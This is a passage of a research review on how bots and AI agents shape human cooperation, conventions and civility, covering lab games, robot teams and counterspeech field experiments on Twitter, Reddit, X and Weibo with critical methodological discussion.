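The first partner's behavior affected how people treated the next one. In the first experiment, people whose first partner played tit-for-tat had about three times the odds of cooperating with the new person as people whose first partner played randomly. In the second experiment, they had about twice the odds. People whose first partner never cooperated began the second game much like the random group, then cooperated less as it went on. These effects did not differ reliably between people who thought their first partner was human and people who knew it was a bot.

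But people cooperated less with a partner labeled as a bot than with one presented as human, and they also cooperated less with the real person they met next, regardless of how the bot had behaved. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating with that person were about half those of other participants, and in the second they were a quarter lower. Suspicion may explain part of the larger gap, because people in the first experiment who had met a bot were less sure that their second partner was real. The second experiment removed that difference, and a smaller effect remained. Harrell and Traeger attribute the effect partly to empathy. People reported less compassion for a partner they knew was a bot, and those who reported less compassion cooperated less with the next person.

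This is the clearest evidence so far of spillover from a known bot to other people. In the second experiment, the benefit of playing with a tit-for-tat bot had disappeared by the fifth round with the new person, while the harm from an uncooperative bot appeared by the fourth round and lasted to the end of the game. It is not clear that anyone learned a norm. The bot's behaviour affected participants directly, whereas newcomers to a forum mostly watch, and someone who has just lost money to a partner ten times may be more wary or in a worse mood. Harrell and Traeger did not ask participants what they thought other people normally do.

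In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some played only with people and others only with AI agents. Each agent was selfish, always helpful, or "fair", meaning that it weighed the common interest against its own and leaned slightly towards its own. The researchers told participants whether their partners were people or AI agents.

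People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, and less often with the helpful and selfish ones. They also guessed how often other participants had cooperated, with a bonus for correct guesses. Those who had played with fair agents guessed highest, above even those who had played with humans. These guesses predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. The main results were the same when the researchers did not reveal which players were machines.

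So an agent can change what people believe others do. But the "other participants" in the question had also been playing with fair agents, so the belief was about how people treat such agents and may not extend to how people treat each other. People who have just cooperated may also assume that everyone else did. Participants still broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people, which suggests that the belief influenced them less when they were playing with a machine.

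### Groups in which machines outnumber people

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested how people cooperate when they believe the other players are machines. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In some groups, each player believed that the other three were machines. Everyone was in fact human, so machine behaviour could not explain any difference between the two kinds of group.

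In the simplest version, players saw only the group's total. In the others, they saw what each player had given, and in three of these they could also pay to reward or punish one another. The table shows how much less people gave when they believed their partners were machines. The rows can be compared with one another but not with Mutzner's token figures.

| What players could see and do | Shortfall with supposed machines (95% interval, tokens) |
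|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions in both kinds of group, but the gap between the groups closed only when players could use both. Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, which they developed after seeing the data. People who received several rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, seemingly to test how little they could get away with, and the threat of punishment stopped this. People also rewarded supposed machines less often, using 47% of their chances to do so when only rewards were available, compared with 73% for supposed humans.

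The researchers also ran a few groups in which players believed that only one or two of the others were machines. These groups gave as much as groups that everyone knew were all human, which matches Mutzner's result for one machine among four. This suggests that people start to give less somewhere between a group that is half machine and one in which they are the only human. However, this comparison was exploratory, and nobody in the mixed groups could see who had given what.

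### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

In a public goods game, more cooperation is better for the group, and everyone knows what it would look like. With many customs, no option is clearly better. A forum's members can settle on either "OP" or "the original poster", for example, and the choice hardly matters as long as they understand one another. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers let groups settle on a custom of this kind and varied how many members were AI agents.

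Each group had 24 members and played for 40 rounds. In every round, software paired the members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each partner described it in one English sentence without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning, and human players earned money based on the score. Nobody told the players what words to use, so a group could agree on a description only through many separate pairings. The human players, students and others recruited from universities in China, knew that any partner might be an AI but not how many agents there were, if any.

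Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between the members' sentences in the last round, with 1 meaning identical sentences. They also measured whether the people had moved towards the agents' original wording or the reverse.

| Agents among the 24 | People | Agreement at the end | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not reliably |
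| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped the people agree, apparently because the agents adapted to them. When a third or half of the members were agents, neither side fully adopted the other's norms, and the group agreed less than one made up only of people. When three-quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but around the agents' norms. Some of that recovery comes from the group's makeup, because among 18 agents and six people, 55% of all pairs are two agents, and agents built on the same model write much alike from the start. But the people's sentences had also become more like the agents'.

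The three regimes produced different descriptions. In the group with three agents, members mostly settled on saying what the figure looked like, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 18, they listed its parts, with words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A separate language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each sentence compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. Chen and colleagues argue that a likeness is easier to remember and to pass on to a newcomer than a list of parts, but they did not test this with newcomers.

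To find out who introduced the shared wording, the researchers took the words that survived in all of the last five rounds and counted who had used each one in the first three rounds after it appeared. They corrected for the number of agents, so a score of 0.5 means that an agent was as likely as a person to have spread the word early. When agents were a third of the group, the score was 0.61, which makes each agent roughly one and a half times as influential as each person. The researchers scored the underlying ideas in the same way, by grouping sentences that described the figure similarly. Agents had less influence than people on these ideas when they were a third of the group, with a score of about 0.36, but more when their share was larger. When they were three-quarters of the group, every lasting idea came from them.

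Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this influence. First, the agents' opening sentences, written before they had met anyone, resembled one another far more than the people's did, so a person kept seeing much the same description from different partners. Second, the agents changed less afterwards. People borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds than they did later, and by then a good part of what they had borrowed came from the agents, without anyone needing to persuade them.

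The researchers tested the second point by changing the instructions to the agents in a group that was one-third AI. Agents that kept to their own wording reduced the group's agreement by a tenth but gained much more influence over its ideas. Agents that copied their partners barely changed agreement and lost influence. In another group with the same share of AI, the researchers used a smaller version of the model, whose wording varied from round to round. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and the agents' influence fell. The dip in agreement at one-third therefore depends on the model as well as the share of agents, so a forum's owner could not use the table to choose a safe share. If agents gain influence by being consistent, a smaller share of newer, more capable models may have the same effect.

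After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own rounds. For each round, they said whether they thought their partner was human or AI, or that they were not sure, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. People were about half a point less willing when they thought an AI had written it, after controlling for how similar the two sentences were and how close the partner's was to the group's usual wording. They were more willing to adopt sentences closer to the usual wording. In groups with more agents, the agents' sentences came to define that wording, so the two influences had opposite effects. In the group with 18 agents, people were 0.9 points more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took for AI. People in that group also agreed least with the description their group had settled on, so they seem to have gone along with it without much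 liking it.

The evidence for this part is thin. Chen and colleagues asked people to guess afterwards instead of assigning labels, and someone may guess that a machine wrote a sentence because it seems stilted. The reversal rests on 54 ratings by six people, and the analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. People also reported what they would adopt, which may differ from what they had adopted during the game.

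The main result has a weakness, because each share of agents seems to have been tested on only one group. Members of a group influence one another, so 24 of them are closer to one observation than to 24, and one group may agree more than another by chance. All the groups described the same figure, and every agent was a Qwen model. The participants wrote in English, which was probably not their first language, so they may have been glad to borrow a fluent sentence. Most importantly, the game paid participants to match whoever they met, which online forums don't do. They had no reason to give a machine's wording less weight than a person's, because the payment was the same for matching either.

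Chen's groups also started with no custom. A forum usually has one already, and an agent that behaves differently has to overturn it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) cites experiments with people in which a committed minority could overturn a custom once it made up about 20–30% of the group. A minority of bots would presumably have to be larger if people gave their behavior less weight, and could perhaps be smaller if the bots, like Chen's agents, never stopped repeating themselves.

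### Treating machines badly and treating people well

A norm depends on people enforcing it as well as following it. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on enforcement with 7,917 people. In their game, a Helper could share money equally with a Beneficiary who had none. If the Helper refused, a Punisher who saw this could give up a quarter of their own money to take half of the Helper's. Then a Trustor, knowing what the Helper or the Punisher had done, decided how much money to entrust to them. Bots filled some of the roles, and everyone knew which ones.

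Helpers shared with 86% of human Beneficiaries and 59% of bots. Punishers fined 48% of the Helpers who had refused a person, but only 27% of those who had refused a bot. Trustors' trust in a Punisher rose by 21 percentage points if the Punisher had fined somebody for refusing a person, and by five points if the Punisher had fined somebody for refusing a bot. Punishers fined bots that refused to share with a person about as often as they fined people who did the same. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports similar leniency toward those who refuse bots in another game, where 22% of participants helped someone who had refused to help a bot and 16% helped someone who had refused to help a person.

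Agents could loosen a forum's norm in this way even if they behaved impeccably. If a member insults a labelled bot and nobody objects, a newcomer may conclude that members tolerate insults, or only that they tolerate insults to machines. None of these experiments tested which conclusion newcomers draw.

Uncertainty about the norm may explain part of the leniency. Trustors who believed that most participants thought a Helper should share also placed more trust in Helpers who shared. Telling Trustors that a large majority held this view had inconsistent effects. In one experiment, the message increased the trust that bots earned by sharing but not the trust that people earned by sharing with bots. In the next, the opposite happened. For the first experiment, the researchers re-invited Trustors about a year after they had taken part, and both analyses included only people who believed the message.

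Machines can also improve how people treat one another. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) formed 51 teams, each with three people and a small humanoid robot. The teams laid railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and a mistake by any member made the whole team fail the round. After each round, the robot said something vulnerable (such as an admission or a joke), made a neutral remark about the task, or said nothing.

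Members of the teams with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the humans, who spoke to one another for a total of 178 minutes across the teams with the vulnerable robot and 83 minutes across those with the neutral one. People with the vulnerable robot also answered each other more as the game went on and described their teams as more fun. The robot had this effect even though everyone could see it was a robot.

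It is unclear whether the teams learned a norm. The robot may have shown that it was fine to admit a mistake, which would be close to Bandura's disinhibition, or it may just have given people something to laugh about. In an earlier, more limited version of the experiment, people with a vulnerable robot more often explained their own mistakes and consoled their teammates, which fits the first explanation. But the researchers did not ask team members what they considered normal or observe them later in another team without the robot. They also did not test a human in the robot's place, so they could not tell whether a person's remarks would have had a larger effect.

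When a machine behaves supportively, people can also become less supportive themselves. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports an experiment with teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider talked more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer small signals of encouragement while listening. Perhaps they felt that the robot had already provided the support. A bot that greets every newcomer to a forum might likewise give regulars less reason to greet them.

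### When the label matters

The games disagree about whether it matters that a partner is a machine, and the differences between them suggest why.

| Experiment | Could people tell what the machine did? | Machines in the group | Effect of knowing or believing that it was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | No | One of four | None larger than 5 tokens in 100 |
| Makovi and colleagues (2025) | No | One or two of four | None found |
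| Makovi and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Three of four | Lower contributions, unless people could both reward and punish |
| Harrell and Traeger | Yes | The only partner | Less cooperation with the bot and with the next person |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | The only partner | None with fair agents |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, if they guessed right | One-eighth to three-quarters | Less willingness to copy, except where agents were the large majority |

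People seem to discount a machine's behavior only when they can trace it to the machine. A player who sees only that her group gave 160 tokens can't tell how much of that came from the one player labeled as a machine, so she has nothing to discount. Makovi's experiment is consistent with this even though the gap was about the same whether players saw totals or individual contributions, because all the partners in that comparison were supposedly machines and players could tell from the total what the machines had given. These experiments don't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of the number of machines. Doing so would take mixed groups in which some players see individual contributions and others do not.

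The presence of other people in a group matters, perhaps mostly because players care whether a human gets the money. In Mutzner's groups, a player who kept her tokens took money from two other humans, while a player who believed her group was made up of machines took it from nobody, as far as she knew. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a study of 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that participants returned a machine's generosity more when they knew that a human would receive what the machine earned. So people may give less to a group of machines because they don't care what machines earn, without having changed their view of what one ought to give.

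Forum readers can see who wrote each comment, other people are usually present, and the share of agents varies from thread to thread. In the thread about the high street, five of the fourteen replies come from agents. That is close to the one-third at which Chen's group agreed least, though those agents were trying to match other people's wording and these are not. A player in Harrell and Traeger's experiment dealt with a single bot and could hardly forget which partner it was, whereas a newcomer who reads a long thread is likely to remember an overall impression and forget which accounts created it. If so, she starts out like a player who sees each contribution and ends up like one who remembers only the total. A label that made her sceptical while reading may then have much less effect when she writes her own reply a week later, though nobody has tested this.

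## Field experiments with bots on Twitter and Reddit

People who play a game for money know they are in an experiment, and researchers seldom see how they behave the following week. Field experiments avoid both problems. Researchers choose real users of a platform, have an account address some of them and leave the rest alone, and then compare what the two groups post over the next days or weeks.

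Most of these experiments are about counterspeech, a direct reply that challenges a hateful or abusive post. In these experiments, an account tells off someone who has just broken a norm or, in one case, rewards someone for a good comment. The newcomer to the high street thread, by contrast, mostly reads what accounts write to other people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people react to approval and disapproval than about what they learn by watching.

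### A stranger objects to a slur

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether one rebuke from a stranger would change how often people used a racist slur. In August and September 2015, he searched Twitter for people who had directed the n-word at another user. He kept only adult white men who regularly used offensive language and excluded exchanges between friends, which left 242 men.

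Within a day of the offending tweet, most of these men received a reply reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". The accounts that replied had different names and the same cartoon face in different skin colours, so that they seemed to belong to either white or black men. Some accounts had 500 to 550 followers, which Munger had bought, and the others had ten at most. Each of the four types of account, defined by race and follower count, replied to between 44 and 50 men, and 51 men received no message.

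Munger called these accounts bots, but a person ran them. In his paper on a later experiment, he explained that he had sent every tweet by hand and used the word "bot" for lack of a better one. Only three of the 242 men accused an account of being a bot. His results therefore show how people respond to a stranger they believe is human, which is also how they would see a successful covert bot.

Only the white accounts with many followers made a reliable difference. In the first week, the men they rebuked reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 tweets a day more than the control group did. The gap was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months there was no reliable difference. Over the month, these 50 men used the slur an estimated 186 fewer times, or just under four fewer times each. The other three kinds of account produced smaller reductions that could have been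 due to chance.

Munger concluded that the men changed their beliefs about what was acceptable only when the rebuke came from an influential member of their own group. That fits the idea of a reference group, but the evidence is weak. A reliable drop in one experimental group and unreliable drops in three others do not show that the groups differed, and each had only about 50 men. Munger also did not ask the men what they believed. A man may watch his language because somebody with 500 followers could embarrass him, without changing his mind about what is normal.

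Some men also disappeared from the data because they had deleted their accounts, made them private, or been banned by Twitter. Munger counted them as having stopped using the slur. In the group that improved, 18% of the men tweeted fewer than 25 times afterwards, compared with 4% of those rebuked by a black account with many followers, so this choice probably exaggerated the first group's improvement. But the results were only slightly weaker when he assumed that the missing men had kept using the slur as often as before.

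About 30% of the men replied to the rebuke, a few of them with more slurs. Munger suspects that such replies hid part of the improvement in the first week. He found the reduction only among the 158 men who showed neither a real name nor a photograph of themselves. Among the other 84, those rebuked by a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day than the control group in the first week. These 84 men were split into five groups, so the increase is based on fewer than 20 men.

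Despite these weaknesses, the experiment measured a change that went beyond the men's exchange with the account that rebuked them, which most laboratory studies do not. Munger counted the slur in everything the men tweeted, whoever they were addressing.

### Partisans in an election

Munger's *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017) used the same method on political insults in October 2016, a month before the American presidential election. Munger used software to score tweets for aggression, then picked out by hand people who were being uncivil to an ordinary user from the other side. He sent messages to 222 of them and none to another 108. Each message rebuked the recipient and came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with about 900 followers who supported the recipient's side.

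Some messages appealed to care for others, which researchers expected to persuade liberals, and some to respect for authority, which they expected to persuade conservatives. A third kind made no moral appeal. In the working paper, both moral messages reduced incivility about equally among Democrats and Republicans. In the 2021 published version, Munger reports that no message had a reliable effect on the first day, but that the moral messages worked better than the non-moral one in the first week.

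In the first experiment, only anonymous men reduced their use of the slur, but in the second, anonymous partisans were much less likely than others to become more civil. Munger thinks that many of the anonymous partisans were trolls who wanted to upset people. One or both of these subgroup results could also be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the moral messages did not differ in their effect, so Munger suggested that shared identity was what persuaded people. The experiment provides little evidence on this, because nobody received a rebuke from the opposing party. Munger avoided such messages in case they provoked more abuse.

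### A covert bot in two forums

For *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) ran an automated bot on two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months. It replied whenever it detected a personal attack, waiting three to six minutes to seem human. The researchers bought an account with a history of posts and gave it a man's name. One of them also posted a few ordinary comments from the account every day, on subjects such as jazz albums and the habits of octopuses.

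The bot assembled its replies from prewritten parts. Each reply voiced disapproval ("let's try to express our points without hurtful language"), appealed to a general value such as respect, or asked the attacker to remember that there was a person on the other side of the screen. The researchers compared the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before the reply and the 60 days after it.

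| Message | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General values | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No message (other forums) | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Attacks fell reliably after each of the three messages, by five to seven per thousand comments, and the size of the fall did not differ reliably between messages. The rate hardly changed in the control group.

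The control group is the main weakness, because its members came from other forums. A change in moderation or in the topics of the day in r/MensRights would have affected only the people who received messages. Those people also entered the experiment when the bot caught them attacking somebody, whereas each control user was assigned a random date. People are more likely to be caught during an unusually hostile spell, and they tend to return to their normal behaviour afterwards whether or not anyone rebukes them. That would explain why the users who received messages started out more hostile than the control group, and why three different messages had about the same effect. The similar effects could also mean that any polite objection works. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by leaving a random half of the attackers in the same two forums unanswered.

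They also included only people who commented at least as often after the intervention as before it, so the results exclude anyone who posted less because the bot annoyed them or made them ashamed.

The experiment provides even less evidence about descriptive norms, although Bilewicz and colleagues described the disapproval message as a way of conveying one. They reasoned that someone told by another user that his words are hurtful may conclude that verbal aggression is unusual there. But the message expressed one account's disapproval, which in Cialdini's terms is a cue to an injunctive norm, and did not mention what most members do. The message about general values also concerned what people should do. The researchers did not test whether users would change after learning, truthfully, that 98 comments in 100 contain no attack.

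A more recent experiment on Reddit was less encouraging. Researchers worked with the moderators of seven large forums, the biggest of which had 37 million members, and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. The experiment included 893 people. The chatbots told stories, stressed the forum's norms or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour. Many people talked in good faith, and some expressed remorse or a wish to change, but over the following month their toxic behaviour did not differ reliably from that of a control group. Those who talked with a chatbot knew it was an AI, which may have weakened the effect. But a conversation gives a chatbot far more opportunity to persuade than the one or two sentences of Bilewicz's bot, so it is at least as likely that the earlier study overestimated its bot's effect.

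### When a language model writes the rebuke

A bot that repeats stock phrases cannot respond to what somebody wrote. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a language model would do better. In June and July 2024, they randomly assigned 2,664 users of X, formerly Twitter, who had posted hateful content to five groups. One group received no reply. Two received prewritten replies, one appealing to empathy and the other warning that such posts could damage the writer's reputation. The last two received the same kinds of appeal or warning, but written by Meta's language model Llama 3 in response to the particular post. All the replies came from accounts with ordinary names and politically neutral profiles, which did not disclose that an AI had written some of them. People operated the accounts and checked the tone of the messages.

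The researchers recorded whether users deleted the original post, how many hateful posts they wrote in the next two weeks, and how the toxicity of their posts changed from the two weeks before. They measured toxicity with Google's Perspective.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
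| Prewritten, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
| Language model, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| Language model, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

The prewritten warning reliably reduced hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply. The language model's appeals to empathy made people less likely to delete their posts. Its warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the prewritten warnings did, and its appeals led to more toxicity than the prewritten appeals. But none of the replies reliably changed toxicity compared with no reply, so the 9.7% in the table is weak evidence that the AI made anyone's behavior worse.

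The evidence for a backfire is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Bär and colleagues made 12 comparisons with the control group and six between the language model and the prewritten messages, so about one of the 18 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Four passed, but the smallest p-value was 0.022, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The result for warnings was also no longer reliable in a further analysis that separated paying subscribers from other users. The AI's tailored replies seem to have done no better than the prewritten messages, and possibly worse.

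Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the AI's writing and felt deceived, but they did not ask users about this. Their design also cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of AI authorship, because the language model wrote every tailored reply and people wrote every generic one. Tailored replies written by people might have done just as badly, since telling someone exactly what is wrong with their post invites them to argue, while a general warning gives them little to dispute.

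The results also conflict with earlier work on which messages are effective. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) found that appeals to empathy worked on Twitter and that warnings had no consistent effect. Bär and colleagues, whose prewritten messages drew on that experiment, found roughly the opposite. They point out that X has reportedly become more hostile since then, so users may no longer expect hateful posts to have consequences. This does not explain why warnings about consequences worked.

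People's opinions of a reply are a poor guide to its effect. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) looks at how persuasive people judge counterspeech to be, and they can rate tailored replies above generic ones. But judging a reply to somebody else's post is different from receiving one, and the people Bär and colleagues studied had just written something hateful.

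### What bystanders make of a counterspeech bot

Some supporters of counterspeech care more about its effect on other readers than on the person who receives it. There is a little field evidence that other readers respond. In a trial on Twitter, researchers randomly varied the replies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages. Replies that encouraged senders to see things from a minority's perspective made them more likely to delete their messages, and the messages also received fewer likes from other users. Readers may have been less willing to endorse a message that somebody had challenged, although deleted messages also had less time to collect likes.

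Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied readers' reactions to a labelled bot in a simulation, not on a live platform. They built a copy of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and recruited 52 people, mostly students, who followed sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet. Each participant chose eight questions and read some neutral answers and a hateful one under each. They then saw a reply to the hateful answer from "Civilbot", which was tagged as the platform's own bot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had written the replies using eight strategies, each combining a question or a statement, a friendly or a harsh tone, and an appeal to reason or to emotion.

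On a five-point scale, participants gave Civilbot an average of 3.3 for credibility and 2.8 for the strength of its reasons. They rated appeals to reason above appeals to emotion, and some found emotional appeals absurd from a machine. One participant said of the bot's expressions of solidarity, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words". Participants became only slightly more confident about challenging hate speech and slightly more willing to join others in doing so, and none of the three features of the replies reliably affected either outcome.

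The interviews suggest why the average effect was small. Some participants took Civilbot's replies as a model for their own, while others felt they no longer needed to respond. When a reply was poor, some lost confidence because even the AI had failed, and others stepped in to correct it.

Participants also seemed to hold the bot and themselves to different standards. They generally wanted Civilbot to be friendly, and some worried about a machine attacking a human, but their own replies to the hateful posts tended to be harsh. One said that writing something harsher helped her vent, while the AI should play a supporting role. This suggests that people can approve of a bot's politeness without holding themselves to the same standard. If so, an operator can't assume that courteous agents will make people courteous, even if everyone likes the agents.

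Everyone in the study saw Civilbot, so there is no comparison with a human's reply or with no reply, and people may have given higher ratings the second time because they guessed what the researchers hoped for. They also opposed hate speech from the start, so Civilbot was confirming a norm they already held. Persuading silent onlookers may be difficult whoever does it. *Tackling hate speech online* (2025) reports an experiment with 250 British adults that tested four kinds of reply, from educating the offender to abusing them. Overall, counterspeech did not affect what onlookers intended to do.

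### Praise from a human and from a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, used praise instead of rebukes and compared an apparent human with a declared bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general Reddit forums. They left about one in nine alone and gave each of the rest a Reddit award worth a dollar, with a short private message that began either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message gave one of four reasons for the award: the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or a lottery win.

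The researchers had expected the bot to have more influence when its reason was logic or a random draw, because people see machines as rational and impartial. They had expected the human to have more influence when the reason was emotional or moral. This is close to the idea that people accept information from machines more readily than they accept approval from them.

People were much more likely to send a private reply, usually a friendly thank-you, to the apparent human than to the bot. They replied to the apparent human less often when the award was a lottery prize than when it praised their logic or morals, so they evidently read the messages. The bot received too few replies to make the same comparison.

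No award increased how much people wrote in the next 12 hours, whichever account sent it. People who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer, shorter, and less positive contributions than the control group. The only sign of a benefit was that people the human praised for their morals received more votes on what they wrote next.

Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values after these unexpected results. They acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears after a correction. The evidence that the bot's lottery did harm is not much stronger. The p-values were 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their length, and neither stays below the usual threshold of 0.05 if multiplied by eight, the number of award types that the researchers could compare with no award. The result for tone comes from only 50 to 68 people in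 each group.

The researchers also separately analysed the people who had thanked the human account, since they had certainly seen the award. Among them, those who had received moral praise went on to contribute more than the control group. But people who thank a stranger are probably more active at that moment than people who don't, so this comparison is biased towards finding an effect.

The lack of an effect contradicts an earlier Reddit experiment, in which anonymous awards made people contribute more. Reddit had since scrapped and rebuilt its awards, which may have made users value them less. Users had probably also become warier of automated accounts after episodes such as an undisclosed experiment with AI comments in the forum r/changemyview. Without telling the researchers, Reddit restricted two of their supposedly human accounts during the trial.

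### Declared bots, covert bots and what readers see

Only Oda and colleagues varied whether users of a live platform thought an account was a bot. They found a clear difference in whether people replied, but no reliable difference in what people posted afterwards. Comparing the other trials can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because they also differ in platform, year and message. In 2015, almost none of Munger's targets said they suspected his accounts were bots. Users who receive a polite rebuke from a stranger today have much more reason to suspect a bot, so a covert bot may now lack both a person's standing and a labelled bot's candour.

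| Experiment | Who the account seemed to be | Who wrote the words | Whose reactions the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger, both experiments | A man on Twitter | A researcher | The person rebuked |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | A man on Reddit | Software, from prewritten parts | The person rebuked |
| Bär and colleagues | An ordinary user of X | Researchers or a language model | The person rebuked |
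| Wang and colleagues | A labelled platform bot | A language model | Readers, in a simulation |
| Oda and colleagues | A human or a declared bot | Researchers | The person praised, and people who responded to them later |

People can learn from rebukes and awards without looking at how anyone else behaves, because these are consequences of their own actions. Brady and colleagues found that people learn this way from likes on Twitter. A rebuke also gives an example of how to behave. Bilewicz's bot was courteous while it objected to rudeness, so if its targets did improve, it is unclear whether they were responding to its disapproval or copying its manners.

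Two of the research teams wanted to study effects on people other than the recipients. Munger planned to measure effects on the men's networks but found it technically intractable. Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 leave a public comment with each award so that they could see how onlookers responded, but dropped the idea because the comments were too generic and repetitive to pass as human. Other users could see that a post had won an award, but not who had given it or why.

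To test what readers learn from an agent's example, researchers would have to place agents in some threads and not others, chosen at random, and have them write ordinary comments without rebuking or praising anybody. Some agents would be civil and some not, some would carry a label, and the researchers would then follow the human readers into threads without agents. Such an experiment would have to be large. The nearest human baseline is the gap between 1.7% and 2.2% that Cheng and colleagues found on CNN.com after mere exposure to someone else's trolling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many people:

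7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Reliably detecting a rise from 1.7% to 2.2% would take about 12,000 people in each group. If an agent had half the influence of a person, it would take about 45,000. Scoring many posts by each reader would reduce these numbers, while readers influencing one another in the same thread would increase them. Bär and colleagues, who ran the largest trial in the table, had about 530 people in each group. On this measure, groups of that size could reliably detect a rise from 1.7% to about 4.7%, but not to 2.2%.

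## What has been observed where AI accounts already post

Bots have posted on large platforms for years, so researchers can also study what people wrote around them without running a trial. This gives them millions of posts by people who were not writing for an experimenter. But people do not encounter bots on these platforms at random.

Suppose the owner of the town's forum had set the five agents to reply in fast-growing threads, and the thread about the high street was growing quickly because people were angry. An analyst who compared threads with and without agents would find ruder humans in the threads with agents, even if the agents had influenced nobody. Similarly, people who choose to answer a bot may already be in the mood for an argument. How much an observational study can be trusted depends largely on how it handles these two problems.

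### A bot that comments on request

Weibo, China's leading microblogging platform, has a language-model bot called CommentRobot that comments publicly on users' posts. Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied about 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024, focusing on users who were encountering the bot for the first time. Posts the bot commented on went on to get 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary by INFORMS, the association that publishes the research.

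The comparison is fairer than it sounds because all the posts in the main sample came from users who had tagged the bot to invite a comment. The bot answered only about 40% of them, so the researchers could compare answered and unanswered posts from users who all wanted its attention. They still had to check that the bot had not picked posts that were already doing well. It usually commented within a minute, before many people could have seen the post. When the researchers counted only the posts on which the bot commented first, the gap in comments was about 24%, and when they compared posts by the same user, it was about 34%. The bot also tended to favour less active users, whose posts probably attract less attention.

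In a further check, the researchers used chance variation in which posts the bot had capacity to answer. When many other people tagged the bot in the same minute, each post was less likely to get a bot comment, for reasons unrelated to its content. This analysis also found that bot comments drew in more people, but it implies that one bot comment would multiply the number of comments roughly seventeenfold, which is hard to believe. Each extra request in the queue lowered a post's chance of getting a bot comment by only about 0.04 percentage points, and with so little variation to work from, small errors become very large. The direction of the effect seems secure, and the figure of about a quarter is the more credible guide to its size.

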